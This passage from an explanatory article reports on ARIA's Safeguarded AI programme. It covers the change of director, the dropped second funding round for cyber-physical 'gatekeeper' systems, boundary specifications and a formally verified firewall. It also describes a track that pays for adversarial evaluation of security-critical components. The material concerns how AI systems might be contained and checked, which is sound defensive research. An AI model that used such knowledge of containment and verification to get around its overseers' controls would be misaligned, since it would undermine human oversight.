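ARIA then announced that Dalrymple would become a technical adviser and that Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, would replace him as director. It also dropped the planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. According to ARIA's programme page, the round was supposed to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, which made sense only if developers might keep high-risk systems off the open market. ARIA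 concluded that events had disproved this hypothesis. Ammann's thesis adds that timely international agreement on "gatekeeper" systems had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for cooperation. ARIA never said that boundary specifications had failed, and there is no sign that it had tested one. But the change removed the most likely place for a test. A second round on physical systems might have included a machine working near people, the sort of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds had asked for. First-round projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. However, a specification based on the body's boundary is of little use in a supply-chain model, which tracks drugs and deliveries.

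In a thesis published in May 2026, Ammann puts cybersecurity first, where attacks are becoming easier and results come quickly. Ammann names no boundary property, but the 39 possible applications in the appendix include robots in human environments and controllers for medical devices, where a boundary property would be most natural. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.

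In the November interview, Dalrymple gave the example in the new plan that comes closest to a boundary, a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet between places such as power stations and water systems. Critch had listed firewalls as examples of boundaries in 2022. An engineer can list every route through a firewall, so it is far easier to model completely than a person, although the hardware can still leak information in ways the model omits. ARIA invited proposals until 1 July 2026 on two tracks. One pays teams to build and verify security-critical components, and the other pays for adversarial evaluation, much as DARPA paid hackers to attack its helicopter.
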